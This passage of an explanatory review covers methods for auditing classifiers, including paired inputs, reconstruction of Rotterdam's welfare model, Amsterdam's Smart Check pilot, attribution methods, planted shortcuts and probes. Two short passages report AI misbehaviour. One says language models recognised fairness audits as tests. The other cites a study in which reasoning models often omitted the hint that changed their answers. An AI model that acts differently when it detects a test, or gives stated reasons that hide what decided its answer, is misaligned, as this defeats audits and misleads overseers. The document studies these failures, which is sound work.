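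Vohra and Ravikiran's most useful result for auditors is that a tie between otherwise identical applications doesn't show how a model would rank real candidates, who are never identical. The models tied four applications every time when only the names differed, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models volunteered that explanation only 2 percent of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference.

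Gao and colleagues avoided the most obvious giveaway by showing one candidate at a time. But neither team could rule out small gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data to find out what they could detect. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. A check like this makes an audit that reports no gap much more informative.

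### Stand-ins and indirect influence

A name is only one cue to a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. The same paper cites evidence that the prose of a résumé can reveal a person's demographic identity even after identifying details are removed.

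Paired inputs miss such stand-ins because the auditor changes the name but holds the college, the clubs and the home address fixed. Any effect of the address is then the same for both candidates and does not show up in the comparison. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, in which American lenders excluded race from housing-loan decisions but used the zip code. Changing an applicant's race while keeping her zip code would not change the lender's decision, even in a segregated city where the zip code stands in for race.

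Their method removes what all the other features reveal about the attribute. Suppose a lender ignores race and approves anyone who has spent at least nine years at the same address. Three applicants from group A have been there for 2, 6 and 10 years, and three from group B for 4, 10 and 18. The auditor lines up each group from shortest to longest and moves each pair of counterparts to their midpoint:

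| Rank within the group | Group A | Group B | New value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Middle | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Longest | 10 | 18 | 14 |

An applicant's group can no longer be inferred from the number of years, but the number still distinguishes long stays from short ones within each group. The auditor then runs the unchanged classifier on the new values. The middle applicant in group B now has 8 years instead of 10 and loses the loan. This is the only one of the six decisions that changes, whereas changing race alone would have changed none.

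With more than two groups, the method uses the median instead of the midpoint. The auditor treats every other feature the same way, and for features that are categories, such as occupation, she reassigns as few people as possible. The indirect influence of the attribute is then

accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

If the classifier was inaccurate to begin with, this difference is noisy, and Adler and colleagues recommend counting how many outputs stay the same.

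One test of the method used 6,000 artificial items. Feature A was an item's row number, B was twice that number, and C was the row number with a minus sign. A decision tree sorted the items perfectly using A alone. An older method that shuffles one feature at a time found that B had no influence, since the tree never used it. Removing what the other features revealed about B cut accuracy to 53 percent, close to guessing. In a second test, a decision tree used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Shuffling people's recorded sex changed almost none of the tree's predictions, but removing the traces of sex from the other features changed 13 percent.

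The auditor needs to know the attribute for everyone in her data, but many owners never record it. The method also alters one feature at a time, so two features that reveal nothing separately may still identify a group in combination. It works on data in columns, and the prose of a résumé is harder to move to a midpoint. An attribute can also influence predictions without making them unfair. If one group works longer hours, removing that difference will change predictions of income even when there is a good reason for the classifier to use hours.

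### Taking apart the Rotterdam classifier

Someone who has the model file can do more than test the classifier on sampled queries. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain one from a European welfare agency and got one from Rotterdam.

The Dutch city had used a classifier since 2017 to decide which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The classifier combined 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, in 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some investigators searched homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

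The journalists proceeded in four steps.

1. Through information requests and negotiation, they obtained the source code, the list of inputs, the city's own evaluations and finally the model itself. The city refused to release the training data, but sent charts of it in a web file whose code turned out to contain the actual records without names.
2. They ran the model on these records and counted which groups landed in the top tenth of scores.
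3. For each input they made copies of the data in which everybody had the same value. To test gender, for example, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman.
4. They changed several inputs together to build profiles based on people they had interviewed.

Steps 2 and 3 can give very different results. Parents' share of the top tenth was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came through other inputs that go with being a parent, such as a past relationship. A paired-input audit would have found only the small direct effect. For gender, the direct effect was larger than the gap in the real records, where other features partly offset the penalty for being a woman. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in those records and nearly 0.02 higher when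 only gender changed.

Changing all the inputs about Dutch skills together had a larger effect. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch skills as with good ones. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

The files also showed weaknesses in how the city had built the model. Age was the most important input, and being young raised a person's score, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. The label covered both accidental and deliberate violations, so a forgotten form could count the same as a planned fraud. One expert who saw the city's accuracy chart called the model "essentially random guessing." The city had written code to test for bias against several groups but confirmed that it never used the code.

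Lighthouse Reports had the model but could not establish whether its scores were wrong, because the journalists did not have the labels that recorded who had broken the rules. Without those labels, they could not compare accuracy between groups or check whether people with higher scores committed more violations. About half of the people in the training data had violated a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients, so the cutoff in the tests was probably higher than the real one. Some of the altered profiles may also combine traits that rarely occur together, such as being 65 and having a toddler.

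The journalists examined the version from 2020 and 2021, and the city retrained the model every year. The city had already paused the system in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to an article from the Pulitzer Center, a foundation that supports journalism.

### Amsterdam's silent run and live pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system and collected the outcomes that were missing in Rotterdam. Its classifier, Smart Check, was meant to select new welfare applications for closer review. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model closely related to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the training data came from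 3,400 past investigations.

The city first did a silent run, in which a classifier scores real cases without affecting them. Smart Check scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022 that caseworkers had already handled, and experts re-examined those it flagged to see whether the suspicion was justified. Lighthouse Reports explains in its account of the project that these checks had no consequences for the applicants.

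The first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group came off worse depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

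These figures imply that the experts considered about 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset worth investigating. With base rates this far apart, the measures could not all have been equal for the two groups. The city chose the second row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities whose past investigation had been justified and more weight to those whose investigation had not. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups in wrongly flagged applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the new model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

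In 2023 the city used the model to choose which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June through August, while the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

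A cutoff that was too low probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary work. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. This new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the gap would be 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 3.

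The accounts also disagree on whether the city had anything to compare the model with. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The silent run had allowed that comparison and showed that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The city went back to those caseworkers when it dropped the model.

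A silent run lets an auditor test a classifier on new cases without exposing people to its errors, but it cannot measure the effect of acting on the output. If hospitals had silently run the pneumonia model, patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care and survived, and the model's low scores for them would have looked right. Amsterdam's run also measured wrongly flagged applications better than missed ones, because the experts re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged.

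### What a randomized trial would add

To measure benefit directly, somebody has to make decisions with and without the classifier and compare the results. In a welfare office this might work as follows:

1. A computer assigns each new application at random to a caseworker or to the classifier for the first screening.
2. Investigators check the flagged applications from both groups without knowing who or what flagged them. They also check a random sample of the others, to find out what each process missed.
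3. The office compares needless investigations, errors found, delayed payments and costs.

Applicants are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average, and any clear difference in results comes from how the office screened them. The comparison covers the whole process, including staff who ignore the classifier or trust it too much. The trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for hospitals works the same way.

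Amsterdam's experience suggests that owners seldom run such trials partly because the trials must be large. Its caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, so perhaps 3.5 percent of people faced a needless investigation. A trial would need about 9,100 applications to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 2.5 percent. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken around 17 months. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so a trial of that length there would have ended after the version it tested had been replaced.

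Trials also face a political obstacle, because the official in charge has to defend exposing real people to a process that may turn out to be worse. Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, wanted to test for about 12 more months. The politician responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot because he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that had shown so much bias. This protected applicants from the model but left the biased manual process in place without a trial of its own. The Pulitzer Center notes that agencies rarely measure the bias of their human process before they introduce an algorithm.

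Outsiders can collect records or send queries to a classifier, but only its owner can choose at random whose cases go through it.

### What each design can catch

The five kinds of correct but unwanted result require different evidence. In the table, a misfiring rule is one that applies in cases where it does not serve its purpose.

| Design | Access needed | Unwanted results it can catch | Main blind spot |
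|---|---|---|---|
| Scores against later records | Past scores, and records of what the owner actually cares about | Proxy labels, and rules that misfire for a group the records identify | Outcomes that nobody recorded or that earlier decisions influenced |
| Paired inputs | Permission to send inputs | Misfiring rules, shortcuts and unwanted inferences that depend on the attribute the auditor changes | Stand-ins for that attribute |
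| Reconstruction | Model file, code and data | Misfiring rules, shortcuts and unwanted inferences, plus proxy labels if the files identify the label | Whether the scores are right, unless outcomes are available |
| Silent run | New cases and the owner's cooperation | Proxy labels, if experts check the real goal, and shortcuts that fail on new cases | Effects of acting on the output |
| Randomized trial | Control over which process handles each case | Harmful actions, and any other kind that changes an outcome the trial measures | The cause of a difference, and harm to small groups |

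Cheap audit designs sometimes work best. Submitting two applications, one with 40 hours of care a week and one with 34, would reveal the combination of rules that made Amira lose her payment. A randomized trial with thousands of applicants might include only one or two people in her position, and their losses would barely change the average.

### Getting access

Most large classifiers are proprietary, and Obermeyer and colleagues say outside researchers have to rely on clever workarounds. Obermeyer's team instead worked with a hospital that held the scores, the inputs and the outcomes.

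Public agencies are subject to information laws, but these laws provide only limited access. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries and had to pay for some of them. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the model, and it sent the training data by mistake. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that other municipalities are mostly less forthcoming.

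Privacy law is a separate barrier to audits in Europe because the records an auditor needs describe identifiable people. Amsterdam dealt with this by running the journalists' tests on its own computers and giving them only totals. Other agencies could do the same, but auditors would then have to trust the agency's numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering in Amsterdam, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

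Access also affects which systems outsiders get to study. Amsterdam answered the first request immediately, which the journalists attributed to its hard work on making its model transparent and fair. An owner with something to hide has good reason to refuse, so published audits probably make classifiers in use look better than they are.

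## Experiments that test explanation methods on known faults

Most of the tests described so far depend on somebody suspecting a particular fault. An auditor who never thinks of changing the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray will not learn that a classifier depends on it. Explanation methods are supposed to identify whatever drove an output, whether or not anyone suspected it. This is hard to check on an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows what really drives its outputs. Researchers therefore build classifiers with a fault they have chosen and see whether the methods reveal it.

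### How the main methods work

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features. An applicant gets 10 points for every $1,000 of monthly income. She loses 6 points if she missed a payment in the past year, or 10 if her income is also below $3,000. The lender approves anyone with at least 24 points. Dana earns $2,000 and missed a payment, so she scores 20 − 10 = 10 and the lender refuses her.

LIME explains an output with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. It makes many altered copies of Dana's application, runs the classifier on them, and fits the surrogate to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Near Dana's income, the surrogate would add 10 points for each extra $1,000 and subtract 10 for a missed payment. These figures are correct for small changes, but anyone who used them for larger ones would conclude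 that Dana needs $3,400 to get the loan, when $3,000 is enough because the penalty for a missed payment is smaller there.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, group it with LIME as a method that alters the input and measures what happens. SHAP compares Dana with a reference, here an applicant who earns $4,000, has missed no payments and scores 40. Turning the reference applicant into Dana one feature at a time costs 30 points in total, but each feature's share depends on which one changes first:

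| Order of the changes | Effect of income | Effect of the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payment | 40 to 20: −20 | 20 to 10: −10 |
| Missed payment, then income | 34 to 10: −24 | 40 to 34: −6 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −22 | −8 |

With 15 features there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so software normally estimates the average. SHAP usually compares an applicant with many others from the training data instead of one. The choice of reference can greatly change the Shapley values. If the lender compared Dana with somebody who also earns $2,000 but never missed a payment, her income would get a Shapley value of zero.

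Dana's counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would flip the output, is an income of $3,000. If she had not missed a payment, an income of $2,400 would be enough, so which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a missed payment against $600 of income. The Shapley values do not show which changes would flip the output. They attribute 8 points to the missed payment, but without it Dana would score 20 and the lender would still refuse her.

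For images, most methods produce a heat map that colors each pixel by its importance. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as relevance and passes it back through the network in proportion to what each part contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

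Counterfactuals for images need a generative model that can produce realistic variants. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two counterfactuals for a classifier that detects smiles. One changes the mouth into a smile. The other keeps the mouth the same and makes a watermark in the corner bolder, which suggests that the classifier has learned to use the watermark.

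### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

LIME, SHAP and heat maps are all feature attribution methods, meaning that they give each feature a number for its importance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these numbers can fail to answer the questions people ask of them. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

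- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference inputs. Dana's do, since −22 − 8 = 10 − 40.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get in a model that used it alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Together the properties leave very little room. If age enters a score separately from everything else, its attribution has to equal the applicant's points for age minus the reference applicant's points for age. Suppose two lenders award these points:

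| Age | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 41 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 (the reference) | 0 | 0 |

A 40-year-old gets an attribution of +5 at both lenders. Waiting a year would gain her a point at lender A and lose her one at lender B. An auditor who sees only the +5 has to give the same answer for both lenders about the effect of waiting. If that answer is right for lender A with probability h, it is right for lender B with probability 1 − h, so the auditor's average accuracy across the two lenders is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin.

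Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behavior near the applicant, under three assumptions. The features must take continuous values, or at least many different values. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of extremely small changes, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for these, because their attributions also depend on how the model behaves at reference inputs far from the applicant.

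The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every model of a flexible type. SHAP could still give the right answer for a particular model, and someone who knew more about how the lender built its model might be able to show that it does. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across models, both in a calculation with polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

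Their remedy is to query the model many times. Raising Dana's income in steps of $100 would reveal the cutoff at $3,000 after ten queries. This works well, but somebody must first choose which feature to vary, so it does not help with a fault nobody has thought of.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of features that largely duplicate each other, such as monthly and annual income. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely on the monthly figure and the other on the annual one. A ranking therefore cannot both describe each model faithfully and stay the same when a lender retrains, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof is short, and a computer has verified it. The result matters most to a lender that gives rejected applicants a list of main reasons, because retraining could change the list even if the applicant and the model's accuracy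 stay the same.

### Planting a shortcut

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) describes an early check on heat maps that did not need a planted fault. Its premise is that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. One test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the heat maps before and after. Another retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights.

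*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much this proves, finding that the result depends on the images used. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided and ordinary backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. The underlying problem was that nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like for ordinary pictures.

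Planting a shortcut solves that problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and has no idea that it relies on a hospital tag. One of their experiments, on classifiers that estimate age from X-rays of the hand, works like this:

1. They paste the tag "MGH" onto the training X-rays of all children before puberty.
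2. They train a classifier on these images.
3. They check that it uses the tag. They take clean X-rays that the classifier puts in some other age group, add the tag, and count how many switch to the group for children before puberty. The classifier counts as faulty if more than 85 percent do.
4. They obtain a sound classifier for comparison, one in which no planted signal moves as many as 10 percent of images to any group.
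5. They apply the explanation methods to both classifiers.

They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested four kinds of heat map, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an output.

Heat maps and the concept method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and examined images with the planted signal. Both methods did worse on the blur, which has no outline to highlight. Heat maps could also wrongly indicate that the fault-free classifier depended on the tag.

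The comparison closest to the engineer's situation used ordinary images without the signal. None of the methods could reliably distinguish the faulty classifier from the sound one on these images, partly because of the design, since an image without a tag has no tag to highlight. An engineer who browsed the training data would also see tagged images, and might notice that the heat maps kept highlighting the same corner. But in an accompanying study of 200 people, no method helped those who had not been told about possible shortcuts.

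*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts the user does not know about. It proposes a measure that can compare every type of explanation method on such shortcuts. All of this work assumes that the classifier's owner is honest, but a dishonest owner can make explanations misleading.

### Finding and repairing shortcuts in images

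Delzer and Bender tested what happens when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong, as may well be true in a hospital. They used five image datasets, four of them in two altered versions each, for nine versions in all. Each altered version had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the more severe version, 98 percent of the images in each class followed the shortcut, which left only eight training images per class where the shortcut indicated the wrong label.

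The task closest to medical practice was to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals. One hospital's slides are tinted pink and the other's are more purple. In the altered data, most of the cancerous samples came from one hospital, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the tint.

The table shows the severe version of four datasets. The middle column gives the accuracy a developer would see on validation data that contain the same shortcut. The next column gives the average accuracy over four equally weighted groups. The shortcut gives the right answer in two of these groups and the wrong answer in the other two.

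| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average over groups | Average after repair with CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Tint of the slide | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |

The cancer classifier looked almost perfect in validation, and was little better than guessing once the tint stopped helping.

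Delzer and Bender looked for the shortcuts using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps into clusters. An expert then judges whether each cluster represents a sensible way of reaching the answer. Clusters make patterns easier to notice than single heat maps do, since a pattern is easier to see across hundreds of images than in a handful.

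SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and it worked reliably only on the artificial squares. It failed completely for gender, and in the smiling data only 20 percent of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. In the tissue data it picked out a few slides with a black bar across them instead of detecting the tint. In the blond data it grouped pictures by background color, which may have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted.

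Delzer and Bender knew the shortcut in every case but still needed many attempts with different settings and had to draw most of the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results, so even five out of nine probably overstates what an unsuspecting auditor would achieve.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the most successful repair method, did not require anyone to identify the shortcut. It generates altered images that flip the classifier's output and shows them to a teacher who knows the task. Suppose changing the tint of a healthy slide makes the classifier report cancer. The teacher sees that the tissue is still healthy, and CFKD adds the altered slide to the training data with the label "healthy." After enough such examples, tint no longer predicts the correct label.

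CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions. Three things favored it. The teacher was a second classifier that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, which a hospital with this problem would not have, though a pathologist could be the teacher instead. One competing method had to reuse the classifier's own training images, against its inventors' advice. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD. The method failed on the milder version of the tissue data, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

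Researchers have also tried to extend heat maps. Bacha and George trace an output to particular regions of individual training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts, such as small patches, that ordinary heat maps miss. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare a classifier's heat maps with those of two other models, one trained to recognize a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and one trained on balanced data. They then group images in which the same regions matter. This can show that a classifier uses different shortcuts for different images, but the auditor has to name the attribute in advance.

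### A causal check for text classifiers

Unknown shortcuts are easier to find in text, because a computer can test a written rule about words on every example. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search and then checks whether the classifier uses the shortcuts it finds. In the main task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had shown that classifiers for this task use shortcuts, tending to answer "follows" when the sentences share many words and "contradicts" when the second contains a negation. Some of the shortcuts that the search should find were therefore known in advance, though nobody had planted them.

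UNMASK works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
3. It looks at examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier makes the corresponding mistake unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
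4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another checks the rewrite. If the classifier's probability for the associated label clearly drops, the classifier depends on the pattern.

The last step matters because a pattern can be common in the data without the classifier using it. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The causal check confirmed nine for BERT, an older language model that researchers still often use for classification, and six for its successor RoBERTa. The pattern that failed on both was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of one label tenfold in the data, so an auditor who looked only at correlations would have ranked it among the patterns the classifier most likely used.

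Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the check on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative, where they expected it to find nothing. It confirmed none of five patterns on one dataset and none of eight on another. This is some evidence that the check doesn't raise false alarms, but the test was easy because the patterns were words of praise or complaint, and a rewrite that keeps a review positive has to replace one word of praise with another. The control also covered only one type of classifier, trained once on each dataset.

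The confirmed patterns were useful for repairs. On a test set designed to make the word-overlap shortcut fail, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from about 52 to 65 percent. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Earlier work using hand-labeled groups had reached 70.1 percent. UNMASK had found patterns for six of the eight groups without being given any of them, but not for the other two, men and women.

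The method can find only patterns that fit into a true-or-false rule about the text, so it misses things like a preference for a certain style or topic. The rewrites are also imperfect. In a check of 100, 94 still had the correct label. An edit may change other things along with the pattern, and the program often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

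### Shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted shortcuts by choosing which recordings to train on. They trained classifiers to tell apart applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In one training set, all the applause came with laughter, and in another, none of it did. They did the same for the other four sounds, each with its own companion sound, and trained ten classifiers in total.

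They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the companion sound, and so confirmed which shortcuts the classifiers had learned. The score in the table is the average of the share of target sounds and the share of other sounds that the classifier recognized correctly.

| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
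| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing about a clock |

Four of the five shortcuts took hold, and the dog classifier served as an extra control.

The explanation method starts much as LIME does. It cuts a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silences some of them, and fits a simpler model that predicts the classifier's output based on which pieces are silenced. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models describe this part, and a text model extracts the sounds that recur in the descriptions of 30 recordings. A sound makes the final list only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

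The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It never reported a companion sound for a classifier that had not learned to use it, a better record than the heat maps had in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. But that record covers only the five companions the researchers were looking for. For the classifier trained on applause without laughter, the list also contained "Beep" and "Explosion." The audio models probably mistook the applause itself for an explosion. The beep seems to have come from music that broke off suddenly, since half of the 30 applause recordings had a music tag.

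An auditor who did not know which sounds to expect would have had to investigate both. Listening to the recordings would settle the matter fairly quickly, and would probably also reveal that the "Continuous Sound" was wind. The method therefore works best for drawing up a short list of possible shortcuts. Because it used only five pairs of sounds, the experiment is weak evidence of how often the method would miss a shortcut elsewhere.

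### Two cases with medical images

In medical imaging, researchers have found shortcuts that nobody planted. Adebayo and colleagues mention a classifier for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Delzer and Bender describe one for pneumonia that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifiers did very well on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps and altered images highlighted features outside the lungs, including text markers. Explanation methods do best in this situation, because the shortcut was visible and the drop in accuracy at other hospitals had already given the researchers a reason to look for one.

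Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans. The models did this accurately, although radiologists cannot. The researchers examined possible explanations such as body size, disease and image quality, but could not identify what the models were using. Achara and colleagues cite this work as evidence that features linked to demographic groups can be too diffuse to pin down to one region of an image. A heat map shows only where the important pixels are, so it helps little when the information is spread over the whole image, as with the blurred backgrounds.

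These models were trained to recognize race, so the study does not show that diagnostic classifiers use it. But it does mean that a classifier could still use race after a hospital removed it from its records, and that a doctor could not rule this out by checking the heat maps. Comparing error rates between groups would be a more reliable test.

### Reasons that language models give

A language model that sorts applications can give reasons for its decisions in plain English. Those reasons are more text from the same model and may leave out what decided the answer, so methods such as LIME and heat maps may still be needed. Researchers can test the stated reasons as they test other explanations, by adding something that changes the verdict and checking whether the reasons mention it.

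*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a known influence on their answers. The experiment gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that pointed to a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models are well out of date, and exam questions differ from loan applications, so the percentages may not carry over to a current model that screens applicants. The result still shows that a fluent and sensible explanation can omit the deciding factor.

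An auditor can check a stated reason with the kind of edit that UNMASK uses. If a language model says that it refused Dana because of her missed payment, the auditor can remove the missed payment and resubmit the application. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Dana's own lender would fail this check even though its formula counts the missed payment, because her low income is enough for a refusal. So the auditor also needs to see how the model's score or probability changes, and to test applicants closer to the cutoff. She may have to disguise the edits, since the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognized an obvious comparison as a test for bias.

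## Experiments on what access to a model's internals adds

An auditor who can only send queries sees a classifier's inputs and outputs. With access to the model's internals, she can also study the steps in between. In a neural network, these steps involve weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for a particular input. Some heat maps use this access, but they only highlight parts of the input. With other methods, she can look for concepts such as gender or dishonesty inside the network.

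### Reading a concept and removing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's outputs or activations. For example, an auditor could run a thousand biographies through a network, record the activations of one layer, and train a probe to predict from them whether each biography describes a woman. If the probe does well on new biographies, the layer contains information about gender. The network may not use that information, so the auditor also needs to remove it and see whether the output changes.

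Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (2, 1) for biographies of men and (5, 5) for biographies of women. The difference, (3, 4), is a direction that stands for gender in this layer. Scaled to a length of 1, it becomes v = (0.6, 0.8). To remove it from a set of activations a, the auditor calculates

a − (a · v) v

For a biography with activations (4, 2), a · v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so the activations become (1.6, −1.2). The effect on the output depends on what the rest of the network does with them:

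| How the network computes its score | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| First activation + second activation | 6 | 0.4 |
| 4 × first activation − 3 × second activation | 10 | 10 |

A probe would find gender equally easily in both networks, but only the first network uses this direction. A removal test could therefore help show whether diagnostic classifiers use the traces of race in their images, a question that the X-ray study of patients' race left open. The test can still mislead, because a real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations and gender may leave traces along other directions too. Removing a direction may also damage another concept that partly shares it.

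### The classifier that took women for nurses

To find a direction for gender, somebody has to suspect gender first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many candidate concepts:

x = b + Σ f<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub> + ε

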